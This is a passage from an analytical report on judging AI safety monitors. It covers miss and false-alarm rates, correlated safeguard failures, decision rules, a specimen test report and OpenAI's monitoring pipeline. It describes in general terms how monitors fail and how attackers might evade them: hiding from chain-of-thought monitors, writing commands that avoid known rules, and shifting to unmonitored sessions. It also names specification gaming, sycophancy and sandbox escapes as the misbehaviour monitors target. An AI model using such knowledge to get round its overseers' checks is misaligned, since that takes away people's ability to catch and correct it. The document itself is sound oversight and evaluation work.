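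Overlapping worst-case and best-case bounds can also mislead, as in the comparison of o3 and gpt-5-thinking. If the base rate is between 0.1% and 1%, the precision of monitor A in the cost example is between 2% and 15%, and that of monitor B is between 12% and 59%. The ranges overlap because A's precision at a base rate near 1% is higher than B's at a base rate near 0.1%. But both monitors would examine the same traffic, and B has higher precision at every base rate in the range.

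The analyst should calculate the difference between the monitors for each plausible set of conditions, then report the smallest and largest differences. Conditions that affect both monitors, such as the base rate or errors in the reference labels, must be the same for both. Other uncertainties can affect one monitor more than the other. For example, an attacker may learn to hide from a monitor that reads the chain of thought but remain just as easy to detect in network logs, so the analyst should include cases where only one monitor's sensitivity falls.

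For the same reason, it is unfair to compare one vendor's own test results with an independent test of a rival's product, or to take each of a tool's error rates from the threshold where that rate is lowest. In the policy-cap study, Pangram had a 0% false positive rate at one threshold and a 0.1% miss rate on GPT-4.1 texts at another, but no single threshold in the published results gave both.

### Both error rates in AutoMonitor-Bench

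Yang and colleagues report separate miss and false alarm rates for each monitor in AutoMonitor-Bench. They also give results for three kinds of misbehaviour: violations of safety rules or permissions, sycophancy and bias (such as giving up a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one), and specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole to appear successful. The next table shows results for two of the monitors when they gave only a yes-or-no verdict.

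| Kind of misbehaviour | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Missed by DeepSeek-V3 | False alarms by Gemini 2.5 Flash | False alarms by DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 6% | 1% | 40% | 47% |
| Sycophancy and bias | 24% | 33% | 18% | 21% |
| Specification gaming | 21% | 10% | 55% | 65% |

Gemini misses fewer cases of sycophancy and bias than DeepSeek and raises fewer false alarms for them. In the other two categories, DeepSeek misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms. Which monitor misses less overall depends on the mix of cases. The paper gives overall miss rates of 15% for Gemini and 17% for DeepSeek, but weighting the category figures by the number of cases in each gives 16% and 14%, which reverses the order.

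A monitor's instructions also affect its error rates. When Yang and colleagues required Gemini to quote evidence for its verdicts, its overall miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%. The same requirement lowered both rates for Qwen3-14B, from 30% to 20% for misses and from 39% to 36% for false alarms. If only one monitor has to quote evidence, a comparison could therefore reflect the instructions more than the models.

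Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model as a monitor, using examples of sycophancy and bias. It missed little misbehaviour in almost every category but wrongly flagged between 64% and 93% of benign cases, so reporting only its misses would have been especially misleading.

These false positive rates would be far too high for monitoring rare misconduct. If one session in a thousand is bad and a miss is as harmful as 100 false alarms, any monitor with a false positive rate above about 10% is worse than none, even if it catches everything. But the benign cases in AutoMonitor-Bench are probably harder to classify than ordinary traffic, because each is a response to the same task as a case of misbehaviour. A company would need to measure the false positive rate on its own harmless sessions before ruling out a monitor for this reason.

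## Which uncertainties would change the decision?

An uncertain input matters to a buyer only if some plausible value of it would change the decision. Sensitivity analysis finds such inputs by recalculating the result with different input values. Despite its name, it is unrelated to a monitor's sensitivity.

### Finding the break-even point

The analyst first names the decision and works out when each choice is better. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a year, and about 100 of them are bad. Each bad session does $10,000 of damage unless someone stops it, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. The company is deciding whether to buy a one-year licence for a monitor, at $100,000. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, each costing $20 in reviewer time, which brings the total cost to $300,000.

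If reviewers stop every bad session that the monitor flags, then with sensitivity s and false positive rate f:

yearly saving = $1,000,000 × s − $100,000 − $20,000,000 × f

At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor saves money if its sensitivity is above 30%.

Next, the analyst varies one input at a time across its plausible range and keeps the others at their central values. The ranges here are illustrative.

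| Input | Central value | Plausible range | Yearly saving across the range | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 55% | 20% to 90% | −$100,000 to $600,000 | 30% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.5% to 2% | $350,000 to $50,000 | 2.25% |
| Bad sessions per year | 100 | 60 to 200 | $30,000 to $800,000 | about 55 |
| Damage per bad session | $10,000 | $6,000 to $20,000 | $30,000 to $800,000 | about $5,500 |

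Only the range for sensitivity includes its tipping point. The number of bad sessions affects the saving more than sensitivity does, but the monitor is worth buying at every number in the range. Reporting the tipping points lets readers apply their own judgement. For example, someone who thinks the false positive rate could reach 3% can see that this would change the decision.

Varying one input at a time can miss harmful combinations, so the analyst should also vary inputs in pairs.

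| Sensitivity | Saving at a 0.5% false positive rate | At 1% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0 | −$100,000 | −$300,000 |
| 40% | $200,000 | $100,000 | −$100,000 |
| 55% | $350,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| 90% | $700,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 |

When both sensitivity (s) and the false positive rate (f) vary, the tipping point is a line, s = 0.1 + 20f. A sensitivity of 40% or a false positive rate of 2% would still leave a saving on its own, but together they produce a loss of $100,000. Similarly, either 60 bad sessions a year or $6,000 of damage per session would leave a saving, but the two together produce a loss.

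### Choosing the ranges

A range that is too narrow can exclude a tipping point, so each end needs a reason. For the 70% to 95% range for test sensitivity in his COVID-19 study, Stoye cites one source that gave 70% as the low end of estimates from systematic reviews, and two others that used single figures of 80% and 90%. He also notes that most of the people in his data had symptoms, and that tests may be less sensitive in people without them. Likewise, a range based on a monitor's performance against crude attacks may not cover its performance against subtle ones.

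Published results for a whole class of tools usually give a much wider range. *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines* (Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues, 2024) collects 2,328 sensitivity figures from 115 publications on AI tools that find software vulnerabilities. The figures range from 7% to 100%, with a mean of 74%. A buyer who knows nothing about a tool might start with this range, but testing the tool on the buyer's own code should rule out most of it.

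Several tests of the same monitor can narrow the range for its sensitivity if its true sensitivity was the same in all of them. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives an example in which data from three clinicians put patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If all three groups of patients had the same chance, it must be 50–60%, where the three ranges overlap. If three tests of a monitor gave these ranges for its sensitivity, the company could buy it with confidence, because even 50% is above the tipping point. But if the tests used different kinds of attack, the company would have to allow for anything from 20% to 100%.

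### When the threshold is what varies

If the uncertainty is about where the company will set the threshold, the analysis must vary sensitivity and specificity together, because any threshold change that raises one lowers the other.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 0.3% | $240,000 |
| Medium | 55% | 1% | $250,000 |
| Low | 70% | 2.5% | $100,000 |

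The monitor saves money at every setting. An analyst who varied the two rates separately would also combine 40% sensitivity with a 2.5% false positive rate, and 70% sensitivity with a 0.3% false positive rate. The estimates would then range from a loss of $200,000 to a saving of $540,000, but no threshold produces either figure.

When the uncertainty is about how good the monitor is, its detection rate and false alarm rate can vary separately, since attackers may learn to evade it without affecting its false alarms. The analyst should then find the best threshold for each of several assumed levels of performance, such as one with adapted attackers and one without.

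### Using probabilities

A probabilistic sensitivity analysis gives each uncertain input a probability distribution. A computer draws a value for every input, calculates the saving and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst then reports the average saving and how often the monitor loses money. Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, recommend this approach for health care decisions. They warn that the results won't reflect uncertainty about any input the analyst leaves out.

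Test data can support a distribution for sampling error. If a monitor flagged 55 of 100 bad sessions, the analyst can calculate how likely different true rates are for sessions like those. But the test provides much less evidence about how likely next year's attacks are to evade the monitor, so a distribution for that may be little more than a guess.

The monitor's estimated chance of losing money can depend heavily on the company's guess about how likely each sensitivity is. If every sensitivity between 20% and 90% is equally likely, the chance is 14%. If the company knows only that range and that the average is 55%, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 58%. It is zero if sensitivity is certain to be 55%. It reaches 58% if sensitivity has a 58% chance of being just under 30% and is otherwise 90%.

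Mezzi and colleagues use bounds of this kind, called probability boxes, because they don't know how the sensitivity of vulnerability detectors is distributed. They applied the method to AIBugHunter, a tool that finds vulnerabilities and then tries to repair them. Its developers tested the two parts separately and reported that the detector found 86% of vulnerabilities and the repair tool fixed 44% of those it received. Multiplying these figures suggests that the whole system fixes 38%. When Mezzi and colleagues treated the detector's sensitivity as uncertain, they found that the figure could be anywhere from 3% to 47%. The top of that range probably includes random variation in their simulation, because even a perfect detector would give only 44%. The bottom assumes that the detector performs as badly as the worst one in their survey, so it is weak evidence about AIBugHunter itself.

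### When two monitors miss the same cases

Companies often add a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on how often both monitors miss the same case. Testing each monitor separately can't show this.

Suppose two monitors each miss 100 of 1,000 bad sessions, and the company acts if either one raises a flag. If their errors are independent, the second monitor misses 10% of the 100 sessions that the first one misses, so the pair misses 10 sessions, or 1%. If both monitors miss the same sessions, the pair misses 10%. If they never miss the same session, the pair misses none. The pair's miss rate can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 10%. The second monitor can also add false alarms. If each monitor has a false positive rate of 1%, the pair's rate is between 1% and 2%.

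This uncertainty can determine whether the second monitor is worth buying. If the expected loss without monitoring is $1 million, the first monitor reduces it to $100,000. A second monitor that costs $60,000 a year then pays for itself only if the pair misses less than 4% of bad sessions. The second monitor would save $90,000 if the two monitors' errors were independent, but nothing if both missed the same sessions.

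Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how a safety argument can depend on whether safeguards fail independently. If ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail together is one in 10 billion when failures are independent, but 10% when they always coincide. By the rule of three, about 30 trials without a failure would support the 10% figure for one safeguard. Directly supporting the one-in-10-billion figure would take about 30 billion trials, so in practice the argument has to assume independence.

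*CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots with seven layers of defence, calculates that only 0.045% of attacks would get through all of them. It labels this figure an "idealized best case" because it assumes independence, and gives a formula for testing other assumptions:

joint miss rate = (rate if independent)^(1 − ρ) × (miss rate of the worst layer)^ρ

Here ρ is 0 for independent layers and 1 for layers that fail together. If two monitors each miss 10%, a ρ of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of 3.2%. The formula helps find a tipping point, but someone still has to measure how often the layers fail together.

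The direct way to do this is to run both monitors on the same bad cases and count the ones both miss. Yang (2026) did this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block, such as dangerous commands. The safeguards were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Missed by both in the test |
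|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 cases) |
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 cases) |

The two language models missed the same cases nearly five times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. If the company got the same results, adding a second language model to the first would prevent about $54,000 of damage, less than its $60,000 cost. Adding the rules instead would prevent about $93,000, even though the rules miss more cases on their own.

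A safeguard that scores better when tested alone isn't always a better addition to other safeguards. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the miss rate of the rules alone fell from 13.4% to 10.0%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three language models had missed.

Buying the second model from another vendor may not help much. In Yang's test, a judge from a different vendor with well-documented results overlapped with the others about as much as they did with each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research showing that models make more similar errors as they become more capable. A company should therefore repeat the joint test when it replaces either model.

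Yang's formal tests did not establish that the rules and the language model miss cases independently. Both missed only seven cases, so the 95% Wilson interval for the joint miss rate runs from 0.6% to 2.6%. The rules missed 53% of one set of 87 cases they weren't designed for. The study also included no attackers who adapted to the safeguards. Someone who knew the rules could write a command that matches none of them and then concentrate on fooling the language model.

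The count also depends on what happens after a flag. One judge often flagged actions for human review instead of blocking them. It missed 1.4% of the cases if a review counts as catching the action, but 9.8% if it doesn't. A company without reviewers should use the higher figure.

### When the best and worst cases disagree

If the monitor's sensitivity were between 35% and 90%, buying it would save money at every value in the range, so the company would need no further rule to decide. With a range of 20% to 90%, buying it would save money at the top of the range but not at the bottom. Economists call this ambiguity if the company can't credibly assign probabilities to the possible sensitivities. Manski describes three rules for choosing under ambiguity. Two of them use the worst cases in the next table, where regret is the extra cost compared with the best choice at the same sensitivity.

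| Choice | Total cost at 20% sensitivity | Total cost at 90% sensitivity | Highest cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | $1,100,000 | $400,000 | $1,100,000 | $100,000 |
| Refuse | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |

**Maximin** means choosing the option with the best worst outcome. Here, that is refusing the monitor, because the highest possible cost is $1.1 million with it and $1 million without it. This rule suits a company that cannot exceed a fixed budget, but it requires giving up a possible saving of $600,000 to avoid a possible loss of $100,000, even if the loss is very unlikely.

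Maximin can also seem cautious while leaving a company with no protection. The result depends on which uncertainties the analyst includes. If the yearly damage could be as high as $5 million, the worst case would cost $4.3 million with the monitor and $5 million without it, so a company following the rule would buy the monitor.

**Minimax regret** means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is buying the monitor. Manski argues for this rule because it accounts for both possible mistakes and the loss from each, and doesn't require probabilities. He contrasts it with conventional hypothesis tests, which treat the two kinds of error differently and ignore the size of the loss from each.

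*Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), a review that mostly uses this approach, notes a common objection that the worst cases behind such results are often implausible. In the company's case, the rule's recommendation depends only on the two ends of the range. The rule favours buying whenever their midpoint is above 30%, so it leads to the same choice the company would make if it took the midpoint as the average. Another limitation is that when data will inform the choice, the rule's guarantee covers the average result over many possible samples, not the quality of the recommendation from one particular sample.

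Opocher suggests updating the worst case once data arrive. For example, if the monitor flagged 12 of 20 attacks in a realistic trial, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity would be 39% to 78%. Buying the monitor would save money at any sensitivity in that interval.

Under minimax regret, adding a third option can also reverse the ranking of the first two. Suppose a rival monitor costs $250,000, and the company can buy only one monitor. The rival catches 95% of bad sessions if the first monitor catches 20%, and 5% if the first catches 90%. The largest regret is now $800,000 for either monitor and $700,000 for buying neither. A company following the rule would therefore buy neither monitor, although it would have bought the first if the rival weren't available.

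**Expected value** means choosing the option with the lowest average cost, so the company should buy if the monitor's average sensitivity is above 30%. This rule gives unlikely extremes little weight and uses whatever the company knows about the probabilities. The main objection is that those probabilities may have no good basis. In this example, though, the company only has to defend the claim that the average exceeds 30%, not a full distribution, because the saving rises in proportion to sensitivity. Another objection is that a $10 million loss counts as ten times as bad as a $1 million loss, which is wrong for a company that would survive only the smaller one.

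Manski accepts that when neither option is better in every case, nobody can prove that one choice is optimal. A company can only call its choice reasonable under a stated rule. None of the three rules covers possibilities the analyst didn't list, such as an attack that disables the monitor.

A company can sometimes monitor only some of its sessions. Manski gives a formula for the split that minimises the largest regret. Here that means monitoring six sevenths of sessions, which reduces the largest regret from $100,000 to about $86,000, assuming that costs fall in proportion to the traffic. The company would have to choose the unmonitored sessions at random and keep the selection secret, or attackers could move to those sessions.

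### What is another test worth?

A test is useful only if its result could change the decision. Suppose the company thinks the monitor's sensitivity is equally likely to be 20% or 90%. Buying the monitor would then save $250,000 on average, so the company would buy it without further testing. If the company knew the true sensitivity in advance, it would refuse the monitor at 20%, saving nothing, and buy it at 90%, saving $600,000, for an average saving of $300,000. The $50,000 difference is the expected value of perfect information, which is the most any test could be worth for this one-year decision.

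If instead every sensitivity between 20% and 90% is equally likely, buying still saves $250,000 on average, but perfect information is worth only about $7,000. This is because sensitivity has a one-in-seven chance of being below 30%, and buying would lose only $50,000 on average if it were. The two sets of probabilities lead to the same purchase but very different budgets for testing.

A company that can't assign probabilities can still put an upper limit on what a test is worth. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) measures the value of learning by how much it reduces the largest regret. If the company can split its traffic, learning the true sensitivity would reduce its largest regret from about $86,000 to zero. Perfect information about sensitivity can't be worth more than about $86,000, whatever probabilities are assigned to sensitivities between 20% and 90%.

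Analysts can calculate the value of learning a single input in the same way. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* notes that this answers a slightly different question from varying one input at a time. In the first table of this section, the number of bad sessions affects the saving more than sensitivity does. But if the other inputs stay at their central values, learning the exact number of bad sessions is worth nothing, because the company would buy the monitor anyway. Research money should go toward measuring sensitivity first.

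Real tests leave some uncertainty, so they are worth less than perfect information. Suppose the company's staff plant five realistic attacks and buy the monitor if it flags at least three. If sensitivity is 90%, the monitor passes more than 99% of the time. If sensitivity is 20%, it fails about 94% of the time. If the two sensitivities are equally likely, the test is worth about $44,500. If the test costs $10,000, the company gains about $34,500 on average, which Fenwick and colleagues call the expected net benefit of sampling. Such a small test is enough only because the two possible sensitivities are so far apart. The calculation also assumes that the planted attacks are as hard to detect as real ones.

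### When to run a trial or wait

While the company waits for better evidence, it goes without protection. Fenwick and colleagues describe similar choices for new medical treatments. A health system can pay for a treatment for everyone while research continues, or only for patients who take part in the research. The second option may be better if adopting the treatment involves costs that the system can't recover, such as buying new equipment, but patients outside the research have to wait.

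Suppose the company is planning for three years and still thinks the monitor's sensitivity is equally likely to be 20% or 90%. A year-long test costs $40,000 and will reveal which it is. The next table compares the average savings over the three years, with and without an installation cost that the company can't get back.

| Choice | No installation cost | $600,000 installation cost |
|---|---|---|
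| Refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Buy for three years without testing | $750,000 | $150,000 |
| Buy now, test during the first year and keep it only if it works | $810,000 | $210,000 |
| Test for a year before deciding | $560,000 | $260,000 |

With no installation cost, the company should buy the monitor now and test it while using it, because waiting would forgo an average saving of $250,000 in the first year. With the $600,000 installation cost, waiting is better because it gives the company a 50% chance of avoiding a useless installation. The two options are equally good at an installation cost of $500,000.

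A trial can be worthwhile even if the monitor is more likely to fail than to work. Suppose the company thinks there is a 90% chance that sensitivity is only 20%, and installation is free. On average, buying for three years would lose $90,000, but testing first would gain $80,000, because the company would buy only if the trial showed that the monitor worked.

These results depend on the monitor staying equally effective for all three years. If attackers or a new AI model made it useless after the second year, the company that waited would get at most one year of savings. At 90% sensitivity, that would be $600,000, just enough to pay for the installation. The $40,000 test would then be wasted, and refusing the monitor would be the best choice.

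## What should a decision-maker require before adopting a monitor?

A buyer needs the counts behind a monitor's error rates, and a description of the test that produced them, to work out the monitor's precision, bounds and tipping points. An advertised accuracy figure alone provides neither. In 2025, the US government acted against a company whose advertised figure came from a test on the wrong kind of text.

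### The FTC's case against Workado

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, advertised that its detector could tell "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a person or an AI had written a text. It offered unlimited use for $49 a month, mainly to marketers, students and other writers.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, alleged in its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, that the company had neither built the model behind the detector nor tested it on the kinds of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% figure came from their tests on academic text. Workado nevertheless told customers that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

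The students had also published results for non-academic text. The model's best accuracy there was 74.5%, and it flagged only 53.2% of AI-written texts.

The 53.2% is a sensitivity, but the FTC called it an accuracy rate when it announced the case, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". A coin toss would also flag half of all human texts. If both figures come from the same test and half of its texts were AI-written, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human ones, so its flags were still informative even though it was poor at catching AI text. The FTC's legal argument doesn't depend on this distinction, because Workado had no evidence for 98% accuracy on its customers' texts.

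Workado settled, and in August 2025 the FTC gave final approval to an order. Workado may make a claim about how well its detectors work only if the claim is not misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for it. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), an analysis of the proposed order, adds that the evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. Workado must also post a description of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. With some exceptions, the order lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $53,088.

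The order sets no minimum accuracy. Workado could still sell a detector that catches 53% of AI texts if it advertised that figure. Buyers therefore have to decide for themselves what evidence they need and how good a monitor has to be.

### What to ask for

A minimum report should start with the monitor's intended use, its version, what counts as one case and the threshold the testers used, because the error rates apply only to that combination. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) advises hospitals to get written confirmation of which patients and uses the vendor has validated the tool for. A university that bought Workado's detector could similarly have asked whether the company had validated it for essays.

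A decision-maker should require the counts and an uncertainty interval for both the false-positive and false-negative rates, because a percentage alone doesn't show whether it comes from 20 cases or 1,000.

Testers should explain any cases they left out of the counts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* removed very short sessions from one benchmark, which eliminated 38% of the harmless sessions but only 3% of the hijacked ones. When Claude, acting as a monitor, refused to give a verdict, the tool treated the refusal as a flag, which gave a false positive rate of 3.8%. Leaving the refusals out would have lowered it to 2.8%.

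The report should state who labelled the cases, whether they could see the monitor's verdicts, how often they disagreed with each other, and how they treated borderline cases, such as attacks that fail to hijack an agent. When the same researchers counted 4,987 failed attacks as harmless, one detector's AUROC rose from 0.47, no better than chance, to 0.63, even though the detector and its scores had not changed.

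The vendor should describe the harmless cases in its test, because testing on easy ones can lower the false positive rate. Separate results for ordinary and difficult harmless cases let a buyer recalculate the rate for its own traffic. The vendor should also report sensitivity separately for each important kind of misconduct. If the monitor judges people, as text detectors do, the buyer should also see false positive rates for groups such as non-native speakers. These results should include the number of cases from each group, since a large test can contain very few from a particular group.

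A vendor can't know how common misconduct is at each customer, so it should report precision for several base rates. It should also give a best and a worst case, with the assumptions behind each. Otherwise readers may take the test result as a forecast, even though attackers may adapt and traffic may change.

Finally, someone other than the vendor should have tested the monitor. A vendor can choose favourable cases, try many versions and publish only good results. An outside tester who depends on the vendor for data or payment may have similar incentives, so the buyer should ask who chose the cases, who paid and whether the vendor could have stopped publication.

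A plan registered before the test gives further protection. The researchers who studied hijacked agents registered one before running Meta's AlignmentCheck, predicting that the tool's precision would be clearly below 50% on both benchmarks if 2% of sessions were attacks. They reported that the prediction held when the tool used Llama but not when it used Claude, where the interval on one benchmark extended above 50%.

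### A specimen report

The next table reports on Tidemark 3.1, a fictional monitor for coding agents. No two test sessions share a project or an attack script, so the Wilson intervals treat the sessions as independent.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Reads the log of each session after it ends and flags attempts to bypass access controls. A person reviews every flag. Not intended for stopping agents automatically. |
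| Threshold | A score of 70 out of 100, chosen on other sessions before the test |
| Tester | A laboratory that the buyer chose and paid. The vendor did not see the test sessions. |
| Labels | Two security engineers labelled every session without seeing the monitor's verdict. They disagreed on 4% of sessions, and a third engineer decided those. |
| Bad sessions flagged | 168 of 200 (84%, interval 78% to 88%) |
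| Familiar kinds of attack | 111 of 120 (92.5%, interval 86% to 96%) |
| Unfamiliar kinds of attack | 57 of 80 (71%, interval 61% to 80%) |
| Separate test with attacks designed to evade the monitor | 9 of 30 flagged (30%, interval 17% to 48%) |
| Routine harmless sessions flagged | 8 of 4,000 (0.20%, interval 0.10% to 0.39%) |
| Harmless system administration flagged | 22 of 1,000 (2.2%, interval 1.5% to 3.3%) |
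| False positive rate for the buyer's traffic | 0.30%, if 95% of harmless sessions are routine and 5% are system administration |
| Missing verdicts | In 4 of the 30 false alarms, the monitor gave no readable verdict. The product treats this as a flag. |
| Not tested | Sessions longer than eight hours and instructions in languages other than English |
| Precision | 2.7% if 0.01% of sessions are bad, 22% if 0.1% are bad and 74% if 1% are bad |

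The last part of the report gives the bounds for 100,000 sessions, of which 100 are bad.

| | Best case | Test result | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | All of familiar kinds | 60% familiar, 40% unfamiliar | All designed to evade the monitor |
| System administration | 5% of harmless sessions | 5% | 20% |
| Error rates | Favourable ends of the intervals | As measured | Unfavourable ends |
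| Sensitivity | 96% | 84% | 17% |
| False positive rate | 0.17% | 0.30% | 0.98% |
| Bad sessions caught | 96 | 84 | 17 |
| False alarms | 169 | 300 | 976 |
| Precision | 36% | 22% | 1.7% |

The vendor could truthfully advertise Tidemark as nearly 99% accurate, since 5,138 of its 5,200 verdicts in the main test were correct. The full report is more useful for planning. It shows that the buyer can expect about 380 flags per 100,000 sessions, should be able to handle about 1,000, and shouldn't rely on Tidemark alone against attackers who know how the monitor works. If the buyer can pay for one more test, that test should probably use additional evasive attacks, because there were only 30 of these and they determine the worst-case sensitivity.

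Separating the two kinds of harmless session also shows that the average false-alarm rate in the test is too high for this buyer. Tidemark flagged 30 of the 5,000 harmless test sessions, or 0.6%. System administration sessions, which are flagged more often, made up a fifth of that sample but only a twentieth of the buyer's harmless traffic, so the buyer can expect a rate of about 0.3%.

### Existing rules and guidance

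Several existing rules and recommendations cover parts of this report.

| Document | Whom it applies to | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| FTC order | Workado, by law | Evidence for any claim about a detector's performance, and a public description of that evidence |
| Royal College of Radiologists' guidance | UK radiology and cancer departments, as a recommendation | Questions to suppliers, local audits of both error rates and renewed checks after updates |
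| Recommendations on detectors of hijacked agents | Researchers who evaluate such detectors, as a recommendation | Seven items on base rates, harmless cases, thresholds and transfer to new data |

The College's recommendations build on duties under UK law. Manufacturers of medical devices must track their products' performance after sale. Hospitals must keep an inventory of software that helps interpret scans made with ionising radiation, including the current version and the year they installed it. A similar inventory would be useful for any monitor, because a buyer that doesn't know which version it is running can't tell whether a test report still applies.

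The Royal College of Radiologists suggests asking suppliers what validation they have done in UK hospitals and on which datasets, how they detect declining performance, and whether they repeat the validation after updates. It also suggests asking about performance by sex, age and ethnicity, and how suppliers investigate errors that customers report. One question, about the tool's "accuracy, consistency and reliability", is so general that a supplier could answer it with a single percentage. The questions leave out thresholds, sample sizes and confidence intervals, so a buyer should ask for these too.

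The researchers who studied hijacked agents have more technical advice. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, they recommend that evaluators:

1. report AUROC together with precision at a fixed threshold and average precision across thresholds, for stated attack rates such as 1% to 10%, with intervals
2. describe the harmless cases, and give the false positive rate for each kind and the sensitivity for each pattern of attack
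3. state what share of the agents' tool calls use tools known from training, and include a test with many new tools
4. choose thresholds without using the test data, report how they perform on each test set, and hide some tool names during training if new tools are likely
5. compare the detector with a simple one based on the text, and change any features that an attacker controls
6. when a detector moves to a second benchmark, also train and test one within that benchmark, and say how failed attacks are labelled
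7. test released monitors in the same way, including their built-in rule for raising a flag

The comparison with a simple detector can show that a test is too easy. On AgentDojo, a rule that looked for five fixed phrases used in the attacks had an AUROC of 0.998, so a vendor's score of 0.99 on that benchmark would be poor evidence that its product can detect hijacked behavior more generally. If a detector fails on new data, the within-benchmark test helps evaluators judge whether any detector could have succeeded there.

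These recommendations cover base rates and thresholds better than the College's list, but they don't include requirements for independent testing or for details about the people who label the cases.

### Do developers set a required detection rate?

Developers of advanced AI models are starting to use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If a monitor is part of that argument, its sensitivity affects how strong the argument is.

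On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines call for live monitoring with high recall, meaning that it misses few of the problems it is meant to detect, and for alerts that reach a person on duty and can pause a training run automatically. They also call for developers to store transcripts so that nobody can alter them. OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

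The account gives no figure for "high recall". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company designed to meet laws in California and the EU, also sets no minimum detection rate for monitors in its sections on risk levels and safety measures. Its highest risk level for loss of control covers models so stealthy that monitoring can't "reliably detect" evasion, but it doesn't define what rate would count as reliable. The framework does require a documented justification for accepting any remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold.

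OpenAI has numerical targets for speed. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule is cautious, but it applies only after the monitor has flagged something.

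Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish detection figures, but requiring a minimum detection rate is useful only if the test is defined. Otherwise, a developer could meet a target of 95% by testing its monitor on obvious misconduct. A better requirement would specify the kind of misconduct, the highest acceptable false positive rate and how strong the evidence must be. For example, a company could require that the lower end of the 95% interval for the detection rate on sandbox escapes (attempts to leave the isolated environment where an agent runs) be at least 80%. A monitor that caught 90 of 100 realistic attempts would pass, but one that caught 9 of 10 would not, because the smaller test gives a wider interval.

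The framework contains a rule that could work for monitors. OpenAI has treated models as having reached a dangerous level of capability when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A decision-maker could likewise treat a monitor as inadequate until tests have ruled out an unacceptable miss rate.

### A silent trial

A buyer can run a silent trial to find out how a monitor will perform on the buyer's own traffic, which even a good report on a test elsewhere doesn't show. In a silent trial, the monitor examines real traffic, but nobody who handles the cases sees its verdicts. The Royal College of Radiologists calls this shadow mode and gives a protocol for testing a tool this way, using the example of one that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays.

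Staff compare the tool's verdicts with the radiologists' reports, which the tool can't have influenced, and experts examine any disagreements. They then calculate sensitivity, specificity and precision, along with the enhanced detection rate:

enhanced detection rate = true cases found only by the tool / all confirmed cases

Suppose a company's existing safeguards find 40 bad sessions during a trial. A new monitor flags 35 of these and 10 others that reviewers confirm. The monitor has found 45 of the 50 confirmed cases, or 90%, but the existing safeguards missed only 10 of those 50, so its enhanced detection rate is 20%. The 20% figure is closer to what the company would gain by adding the monitor.

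When the tool and the radiologist both miss a collapsed lung, the audit in the College's protocol counts the case as a true negative because the two agree. A company that follows the protocol should therefore also have experts check a random sample of the cases that neither its existing safeguards nor the monitor flagged.

The trial is also the time to check the threshold, since in the hijacked-agent study thresholds failed to carry over even for detectors that still ranked sessions well. If the monitor raises an alert about serious harm during the trial, someone outside the team being studied should be able to act on it, even if this makes the trial less independent, because letting the harm continue would be worse.

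### Auditing a monitor in use

After adoption, reviewers will normally check the flags, but the company must also keep sampling unflagged cases. OpenAI does this in the monitoring system it described in October 2026. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that small classifiers first examine a model's internal activity and send anything suspicious to an AI reviewer, which reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and actions. An investigating agent then examines what the reviewer flags. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers did not flag. Activity from its most advanced training runs and internal coding agents goes straight to the reviewer.

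If a perfect reviewer found nothing in a 5% sample, the classifiers could still have missed up to 58 bad cases, however much traffic there was, because a 5% sample has about a 5% chance of containing none of 58. The real reviewer is also an AI model, so the sample can't reveal misconduct that the reviewer and the classifiers would both miss.

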